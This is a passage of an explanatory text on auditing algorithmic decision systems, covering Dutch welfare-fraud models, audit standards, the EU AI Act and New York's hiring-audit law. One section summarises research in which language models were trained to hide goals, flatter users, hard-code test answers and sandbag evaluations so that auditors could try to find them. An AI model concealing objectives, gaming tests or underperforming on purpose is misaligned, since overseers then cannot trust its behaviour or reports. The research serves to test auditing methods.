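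Strange code can also turn out to be reasonable. Experts who examined the breathalyser found that it averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third reading, and so on. The last of four readings therefore counts for half of the result, the third for a quarter and the first two for an eighth each. (Bellovin and colleagues write that the first reading counts most, but under this formula the last one does.) The court accepted this method because the last air to leave the lungs gives the best indication of blood alcohol. An auditor who reported the formula as a fault without asking about its purpose would have been wrong.

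Removing one rule at a time can lead an auditor to underestimate the harm. Suppose a childless applicant has permit B, no income and three recent moves. If the office deletes only the permit rule, the applicant gets 1 point and is still refused because of the moves rule. If it deletes only the moves rule, the permit rule still causes a refusal. Each test suggests that the deleted rule made no difference to this person, but the applicant would get the benefit if the office deleted both. An auditor who has found several suspicious rules should therefore also remove them together.

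Tests based on code have a similar weakness, because they cover only the distinctions the programmer thought of. So the nine tests of the benefit program didn't reveal the problem with missing incomes, and generating more tests from the same code won't help. The tester needs a list of the special values in the register, and has to ask the people who maintain the register what each value means.

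## Audits of learned models with different levels of access

Suppose the invented benefit office drops its hand-written rules and fits a model to past cases, to decide which applications to investigate. A reviewer who asks for the source code might receive this:

```
cases  = past applications that inspectors chose to check
target = whether the inspector found an error
inputs = income, children, moves, permit type
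model  = 500 decision trees fitted to the cases

for each new application:
    if the model's score > 0.6:           investigate
    if permit type is B and income = 0:   investigate
```

No line of code shows how moving house affects the score, because that depends on the decision trees the program builds from past cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on the type of model, its settings and the learning method. An auditor therefore needs access to the finished model to find out how it treats people.

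### What the training code still shows

The script records several human decisions, and a reviewer can question each of them. For example, the office wants to find errors, but the target contains only the errors that inspectors found. If inspectors searched the files of frequent movers more thoroughly, the model will learn that frequent movers make more errors. The cases also leave out everyone whom the inspectors never suspected.

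Facebook's News Feed shows how much a choice of target can matter. Around 2017, one of its formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found only in 2019 that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weight. A reviewer could have found the weight quickly, though predicting its effect would have been harder.

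Auditors can also learn from a model's list of inputs. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) imagines a credit model that uses the quality of a borrower's clothes. Good clothes may well correlate with a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow them. Kroll thinks a proper review should reject such a model however well it predicts.

The last two lines of the script are ordinary code. The cut-off of 0.6 determines how many people the office investigates, and the old permit rule remains as an override that ignores the score. A reader will spot the override at once, but a black-box tester can't examine such filters separately from the model, as Casper and colleagues note. The reader may also notice that the script doesn't handle missing incomes, so the model will treat 9,999 as an income and learn whatever pattern the past cases contain.

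Kroll argues that these human choices matter more than the mechanism inside the model. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and an auditor can demand the evidence for that decision. Detailed explanations of the mechanism can do harm if they make a bad model look credible.

### Rotterdam's model, from the inside

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they had broken the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The consulting firm Accenture, which helped build the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to an article from the Pulitzer Center, an organisation that funds journalism. This gave reporters a specific claim to test.

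Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the material. The city handed over the training code, the list of 315 inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the model file. It withheld the training data to protect privacy but sent charts of each variable. The file that displayed the charts turned out to contain that data, without names or postcodes.

Reading this material already revealed a good deal:

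- The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance, and about 20 variables concerned language, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.
- Age had by far the most influence on the score, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of that size would have had about 880.
- Many recipients had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The model gave a disproportionate number of them high scores.
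- The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

The unexplained zero resembles the invented register's 9,999, and a tester without the data would have had little chance of noticing it.

The code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed it had not used the script, though it said similar internal assessments had found bias. At pymetrics, by contrast, every path through the standard code led to the bias test. Reading code can show that a check exists, but if someone has to start it by hand, the auditor must also ask for the results.

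The model itself was harder to read because its score combined the results of 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. Lighthouse Reports therefore ran the model instead. It first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. It then made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both.

Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had hidden part of the effect. For parents, most of the gap came from things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data, but changing everyone's record to show one child raised the share of people above the threshold by a factor of only 1.09.

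To deal with proxies, the reporters also changed related inputs together. When they set every variable that measures language skill so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many when everyone was a migrant mother as when everyone was a single Dutch man. Some of these altered records may have combined attributes that no real recipient has.

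Because Lighthouse Reports did not learn which people in the data had broken the rules, it could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. Rotterdam accepted the findings overall and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results.

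The main experiment used only inputs and outputs, so in principle someone with black-box access could have done it. In practice, the reporters needed the list of inputs, realistic records to alter, and a copy of the model they could run as often as they liked without the city watching.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and likely proxies such as postal codes.

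Smart Check was among the easiest learned models to inspect. It had only 15 inputs and was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so a reader can see how, for example, the number of addresses on file changes the score.

The city measured bias by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts check the ones it flagged. The table shows the results that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first version.

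| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

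It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. Among the others, it did the opposite. On the old applications, this almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the bias against full-time parents.

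Lighthouse Reports is only partly right to describe such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. If two groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigation, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot give both groups the same rate of flagging, the same share of flags that are wrong and the same risk that a blameless applicant is flagged. But a poor model can still improve on all three measures at once.

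The city then used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed.

| Who chose the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch applicants |
| First model, old applications | Men, non-Dutch applicants |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Men; almost no gap by nationality |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women, Dutch applicants |

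In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city shelved it in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to the cut-off of 0.56, which was probably too low because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and the investigators' judgements may have contributed, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. In either case, nobody could have predicted the reversal without data on new applicants, even if they knew exactly how each input affected the score. The city's entry in the Dutch government's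 algorithm register correctly stated that it had analysed the model for bias, but the analysis used old applications.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual outcomes, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests correctly and report the totals accurately. The city failed to reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some numbers differed slightly from those in its published bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considers the arrangement a possible template for other audits.

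In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked Amsterdam to stop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Testing the model could not have resolved this objection, because it concerned the policy.

### Tools for looking inside neural networks

A language model has billions of weights, and a reader can learn nothing from a single one. Researchers have developed several tools meant to do for such models what static analysis does for ordinary code. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. The "logit lens" translates the model's activity at an intermediate stage into words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits this activity into features that people can try to label. With steering,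 researchers change the activity directly, for instance by adding a pattern associated with honesty, and observe how the answers change.

To show what such tools could offer, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers than any set of sample conversations. But a classifier that succeeds doesn't prove that the chatbot does, because a model can contain information about a user that doesn't affect its answers.

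In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help an auditor work out a decision rule. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in giving explanations.

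The auditor was another language model. It received ten of the audited model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others by the same model. The table shows how often its predictions were correct.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
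| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model directly worked best when its answers were truthful. When they were not, only the gradient methods helped, by three to five percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores largely reflected whether a field mattered to the decision, while the logit lens mostly reflected which field it was. Even the best method reached only 61% accuracy on rules with four fields, where guessing would give about 50%.

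The experiment may overstate the value of inside access because the auditor could not choose which cases to see. A real auditor with black-box access could change one field at a time and learn much of what the gradients revealed.

It may also understate the value of some tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training had damaged the Pando models' general abilities. When the researchers retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that recovered most, although this correlation doesn't prove that the damage was the cause.

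### Blind audits with planted faults

In a blind audit, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. For one such audit in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this from questioners. Four teams with different levels of access examined the model, and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

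In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained the models not to disclose it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

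With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and then forced the first words of the answer, made the model write the user's next message, or had it continue plain text outside any conversation. None of these tools looked inside the model. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on those trained most thoroughly not to confess.

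Inside information sometimes misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

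The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might do better with the same evidence. Black-box access also means different things in different studies. A public chat window usually doesn't let users force the start of an answer or remove the conversation format, so an outside auditor might not be able to use AuditBench's best tools. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

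Wang and colleagues came closer to an audit for discrimination. They trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young people or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three inside tools helped with race, but steering made the results for age worse. Without inside tools, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. An auditor can't rely on models to do this, because a model may use a patient's age or race without mentioning it.

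### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently. Researchers first developed many of the successful attacks on closed models by working on open ones. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

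*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* replies that queries test the same system that people face. The paper accepts that outputs reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or care, both of which can matter in court. But it overstates the reliability of black-box audits when it describes their results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since an operator can falsify the answers.

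The experiments on language models support the reply in one respect, because current tools for reading weights add little and sometimes do harm. But the Dutch cases don't show that queries are enough. Outside-the-box access helped most there: the list of inputs, the training data, the cities' own evaluations and, in Amsterdam, the outcomes of investigations. An auditor of a scoring system who can't get everything should probably ask for these materials, and for permission to run the model freely, before asking for the weights.

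Developers worry that such access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Alternatively, auditors could write tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer could then run those tests on the real model and data. Amsterdam's arrangement resembled the second option.

### From language models to scoring systems

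An auditor can probably learn more about a scoring system than the results on language models suggest. A language model accepts any text, so the AuditBench agent first had to guess what kind of fault to look for. Rotterdam's model had 315 named inputs, and the reporters could vary each of them in turn. Although they could not try every combination, they could build profiles from the inputs that mattered most.

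A model's internals are also easier to read when it consists of decision trees or adds up separate contributions. The rules of such models are exact, so the weakness of the logit lens doesn't apply to them. Solvers can map some tree models completely, but those in the earlier experiments had 50 trees, and Rotterdam's 500 may be too many. Complete fairness proofs for neural networks are still limited to small networks.

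Natural faults can be harder for an auditor to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault may leave traces that make it easier to find. Each of their models also had a single planted behaviour that can be described in one sentence. The bias in Rotterdam's system came from many inputs, each with a modest effect, so an auditor looking for a single bad rule could easily have missed it.

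## Audit standards, and how audits are done in practice

Journalists and academics who audit a decision system mostly choose their own methods and the order in which to use them. Auditors who work under a standard or a law have less freedom, because the rules can determine what they compare the system with, whom they must warn in advance and how much they must find out without access to the code.

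### The steps of an IEEE 1028 audit

Standard 1028 from IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, describes a procedure for auditing software. IEEE (2008) published the latest edition in August of that year and made it inactive in November 2019, an administrative step for standards that nobody has revised within ten years. The steps are still useful, though, and the example of the invented benefit office can show how they work.

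Suppose an ombudsman wants to know whether the office decides applications lawfully. In the standard's terms, the ombudsman is the initiator, who decides that an audit is needed, sets its purpose and scope, and chooses the criteria and the auditors. A lead auditor plans the work and manages the team. The other auditors examine the program and its documents, a recorder writes down what they find, and the office provides a contact person and any information the team requests. One auditor can do all the examining. All auditors must be independent of the organisation that developed the program.

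The inputs include the program, background on the office, records of earlier audits and the audit criteria. The result can depend on the criteria, since the permit rule may meet the office's written requirements and still violate the statute. NASA's guidance on software audits recommends defining the criteria before a project starts, so the developers know what the auditors will look for.

The audit can begin once it meets the entry criteria: someone with authority has approved it, its objective is clear and the inputs are available. A lead auditor who still lacks the register's documentation should get it from the office before the audit begins, because without it the team will probably overlook the problem with missing incomes.

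The audit plan comes next and is the natural place to choose among the three methods. For the benefit office, the plan could include nine tests (one per path), an information-flow analysis to check that addresses don't affect decisions, and a reading of the code alongside the statute. IEEE 1028 leaves these choices to the auditors.

At the opening meeting, the auditors tell the audited organisation what they will examine and when. This helps honest staff prepare, but it also warns anyone who is dishonest. The procedure relies on the organisation's cooperation, so an auditor who suspects a defeat device should secure a copy of the program and the decision records before the meeting.

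The auditors then collect evidence by interviewing staff, examining documents and watching processes. Code review and static analysis both examine a document, the source code, while dynamic testing is closer to watching a process. Interviews can supply information that none of these three methods provides, such as what 9,999 means in the register.

Under the standard, auditors should also go beyond the plan if necessary to establish the full extent of a problem. For example, after finding the permit rule in the code, they could search past decisions for people refused under it. Under NASA's guidance, auditors must base their conclusions only on the evidence collected, and should assess records rather than personalities.

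Each finding is a statement of fact supported by evidence, and the auditors classify it as major or minor. IEEE 1028 bases this classification on the finding's likely effect on the product's quality, cost or schedule, which suits a software project better than a benefit office. An ethical audit needs a scale that reflects harm to people. On that scale, the permit rule is a serious fault even though it affects few applicants, because it denies the benefit to people who have no income at all.

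Before the closing meeting, the auditors discuss their findings with the office so staff can correct any misunderstandings. For example, a formula that looks strange to the auditors may have a good scientific reason.

The audit meets its exit criteria when the lead auditor has delivered the report and the auditors have finished any follow-up work within the audit's scope. IEEE 1028 doesn't specify what must happen to the results. The ombudsman decides what to ask of the office, and the audit can formally end with all three faults still in the program.

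### How an audit differs from an inspection or a walk-through

IEEE 1028 also covers management reviews, technical reviews, inspections and walk-throughs. An earlier version, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Software Reviews* (1998), describes inspections and walk-throughs under the same headings, from responsibilities and inputs to exit criteria and outputs. However, inspections and walk-throughs serve different purposes from audits.

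| | Audit | Inspection | Walk-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the software conform to the criteria? | Where are the faults in this document or code? | Do colleagues understand the work and see problems in it? |
| Who leads | An independent lead auditor | A trained leader who did not write the code | Usually the author |
| Who takes part | Auditors, with help from the organisation | A small group of the author's peers | The author's colleagues |
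| Result | A report to the initiator | A list of faults and a decision on rework | Comments and suggested changes |

An inspection can provide evidence for an audit. If programmers at the benefit office inspected the code last year and recorded the moves rule as a fault, the auditors can ask why the rule is still there. An inspection that found no faults doesn't prove that the program is lawful, because the inspectors may have compared the program only with the office's requirements.

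A walk-through is weaker evidence because the programmer controls the presentation and can pass over awkward parts. It can still save an auditor a lot of time with a large program. Asking the programmer to follow one refused application through the code, line by line, may be the fastest way to learn where the relevant rules are.

### An audit by the company's own staff

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of an audit from IEEE 1028 but has a company's own employees do the audit before the product launches. Outside auditors usually arrive after a system has already affected people, and often see only its outputs. Internal auditors can also examine training data and unfinished models, and they can recommend abandoning a project.

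The framework has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Closest part of IEEE 1028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Purpose, scope and criteria |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and begin listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview records | Planning and interviews |
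| Artifact collection | Check that the developers have documented their work | Checklist, model cards, datasheets | Inputs and entry criteria |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks | Evidence collection |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to change | Plan for reducing risks, design history, final report | Findings, report and follow-up |

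A model card describes how the developers built a model, what they intend it for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet does something similar for a dataset.

The auditors choose their tests with a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. They list the ways the system could fail, estimate how likely and how severe each failure is, and give priority to the worst. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical products. One screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

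Even the photo booth might not work for people whose expressions the model doesn't recognise, such as some autistic people. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training data were 45 or younger. The auditors could recommend more varied data, or a button that lets customers take the picture themselves. But they might advise the company to cancel the child abuse tool.

The framework's main advantage over a plain conformance audit is that it considers the system's purpose early. Amsterdam's committee of welfare recipients objected to scoring every applicant at all, and an objection like that should come up during scoping, before anyone has spent years on a model.

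The framework is weaker on code. The documents it requires do not include a source code review, although internal auditors could easily get the code. A model card that described only the model would not mention an override such as the permit rule in the invented office's learned system, and testers could easily miss it. Adding a code review to the testing stage would take little extra work.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they warn against audits that merely manage its reputation. They illustrate the framework only with invented clients, so the paper gives no evidence of how many faults the framework helps auditors find in practice.

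### What newer standards add

IEEE 7003-2024 deals specifically with algorithmic bias. It calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a record of the decisions they make about bias over a system's life. An auditor could use this record to see which groups the developers considered and which proxies they knew about.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. An organisation can have an outside body certify that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for these certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

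A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how an organisation is managed, but it provides little evidence about a particular program. For example, the benefit office could assess its risks every year, train its staff well and still run the moves rule.

ISO 19011 is the general guideline for auditing management systems, and ISO (2026) has published a new edition. The draft of that edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2025), has nearly the same sequence as IEEE 1028: an opening meeting, collecting and verifying information, findings, conclusions, a closing meeting, a report and follow-up.

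The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) describes methods for testing AI systems, including metamorphic testing, and the newer ISO/IEC 42119 series continues this work. These documents help a tester who doesn't know the correct outputs, but someone still has to decide which relations between inputs and outputs the law requires.

### Who may see the model or the code under the EU's AI Act

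The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and credit. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product legislation, such as AI in certain medical devices.

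Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefit office could therefore run an unchanged model for more than two and a half years after the duties start. The original benefit program would probably never fall under the Act, which doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people.

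Providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, are the first to assess hiring, benefit and credit systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, they check compliance themselves, without a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Notified bodies are involved in assessing some biometric systems and some regulated products, and the Commission can later extend their role to other high-risk systems.

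Where a notified body does assess a system, the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out how it gets access:

1. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It can require further evidence or further tests from the provider.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out its own.
4. It can see the training and trained models, including their parameters, only if this is necessary, it makes a reasoned request, and all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient".

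The conditions described earlier for national supervisory authorities to see source code are slightly looser. In the wording the European Commission reproduces, testing and other checks must "have been exhausted *or* proved insufficient" (emphasis added). An authority therefore doesn't have to run every conceivable test first if it can explain why tests won't answer its question.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*, an equality body or similar institution obtains documents through the supervising authority. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask the authority to organise testing and can be closely involved in it. The article doesn't give the body its own access to source code.

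The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over a smaller set of systems, mainly those built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, inspect premises and appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

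Auditors often need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for discrimination. The amending law also lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate. But providers may not let other parties see the data, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect privacy, but they could prevent an independent auditor from repeating the provider's calculation.

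### Should the code come last?

Leaving the code until last protects trade secrets and can save auditors a lot of reading. The Volkswagen investigation followed the same order, from road tests to firmware.

The order works badly for rare rules, because the faults that most need a code review are the least likely to trigger one. If tests miss the permit rule, the result is clean and an authority has no obvious reason to ask for the code. It is also hard to define when testing is "exhausted", because an auditor can always run more tests.

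The order has the same drawback where nobody can recognise a wrong answer, as with New York's DNA program.

An authority can deal with part of this problem by relying on the words "or proved insufficient". It could calculate how many tests it would take to find a rare rule, or point out that there is no accepted answer to compare the output with, and ask for the code on that basis. It is unknown whether courts will accept such an argument, because the duties it would enforce don't apply yet.

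The order also treats all code alike, although some code takes much longer to read than other code. A training script like the invented office's has only a few lines. It would make more sense to let authorities read the rules around a model at the start, including its cut-off scores and overrides, and keep the stricter conditions for the rest. Civio made a similar offer in the BOSCO case when it agreed to accept only the code that makes the decision.

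### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is much narrower. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

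The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An employer meets this test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if a low score usually leads to rejection.

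The audit consists of calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require anyone to read the code, run paired tests or check whether the tool predicts job performance. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

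The measure for scoring tools can miss large differences in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer then interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men. The selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. (Such software doesn't always make or support decisions in a way that the law covers.)

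| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports based on data from the tool's actual use | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits missing some applicants' race or sex | 83% |
| Audits that did not identify the job | 62% |
| Audits that did not state when the employer first used the tool | 86% |

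The law requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, the law allows auditors to leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

Some audits used made-up test data that showed nothing about how the tool treats applicants. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

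When audits used real data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report, because the law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies. The research on pymetrics showed that combined figures can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

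Missing data could also change many of the results. Suppose the tool selects 50% of the most selected group and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to another group. The second group's impact ratio is 0.90. Now suppose 50 more applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and its ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

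Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants are distributed across groups in the same way as the other applicants, the figure is 28%. These bounds show that some audits establish little, but they are not evidence that the tools discriminate.

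The researchers also had difficulty following the tools over time. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Employers and auditors often posted a new report at the old address, which erased the previous one.

### Missing reports and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law, doesn't use an automated hiring tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* attributes the low numbers partly to employers' discretion over whether their tools are covered, and notes that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

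Employers with poor results have a reason to use that discretion, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Tools without a published audit may not do as well.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. But applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, especially if the employer didn't notify them as required, so they may have little reason to complain.

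In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also re-examined 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found only one.

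The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Watching a demonstration would be better than reading a summary, but a few cases chosen by the employer would still be poor evidence, so inspectors should bring their own.

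Auditors working under the New York law described similar difficulties in interviews by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise. They had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law was open enough to interpretation to let bad actors choose favourable data. In a broader study, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI and examined 435 tools. Many of the tools helped to set standards or evaluate systems, but practitioners had less support for discovering harms or holding anyone accountable.

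### Audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look better than the evidence justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found several audits that may fit this description. One used only test data and showed a dashboard with every result in green. A vendor claimed its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, though the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

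An employer can also get a good result by choosing the data. If seven in ten possible datasets would give a ratio below 0.8, an employer that tries five independent ones has an 83% chance of finding at least one that passes. The public would see only the passing result. Paying the auditor regardless of the result, as the pymetrics contract did, doesn't prevent this if the client selects the data.

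The best defence of New York's law is that compliance with its narrow standard can be checked. Gerchick and colleagues could spot impossible ratios because the law defines the calculation, and the Comptroller could show that the department had overlooked potential violations because both offices had reviewed the same published documents. If the law instead imposed a broader duty to make hiring tools "fair", an employer could claim to have met it and nobody could easily prove otherwise. Raji and colleagues face the same difficulty, since a company's own ethical principles rarely specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

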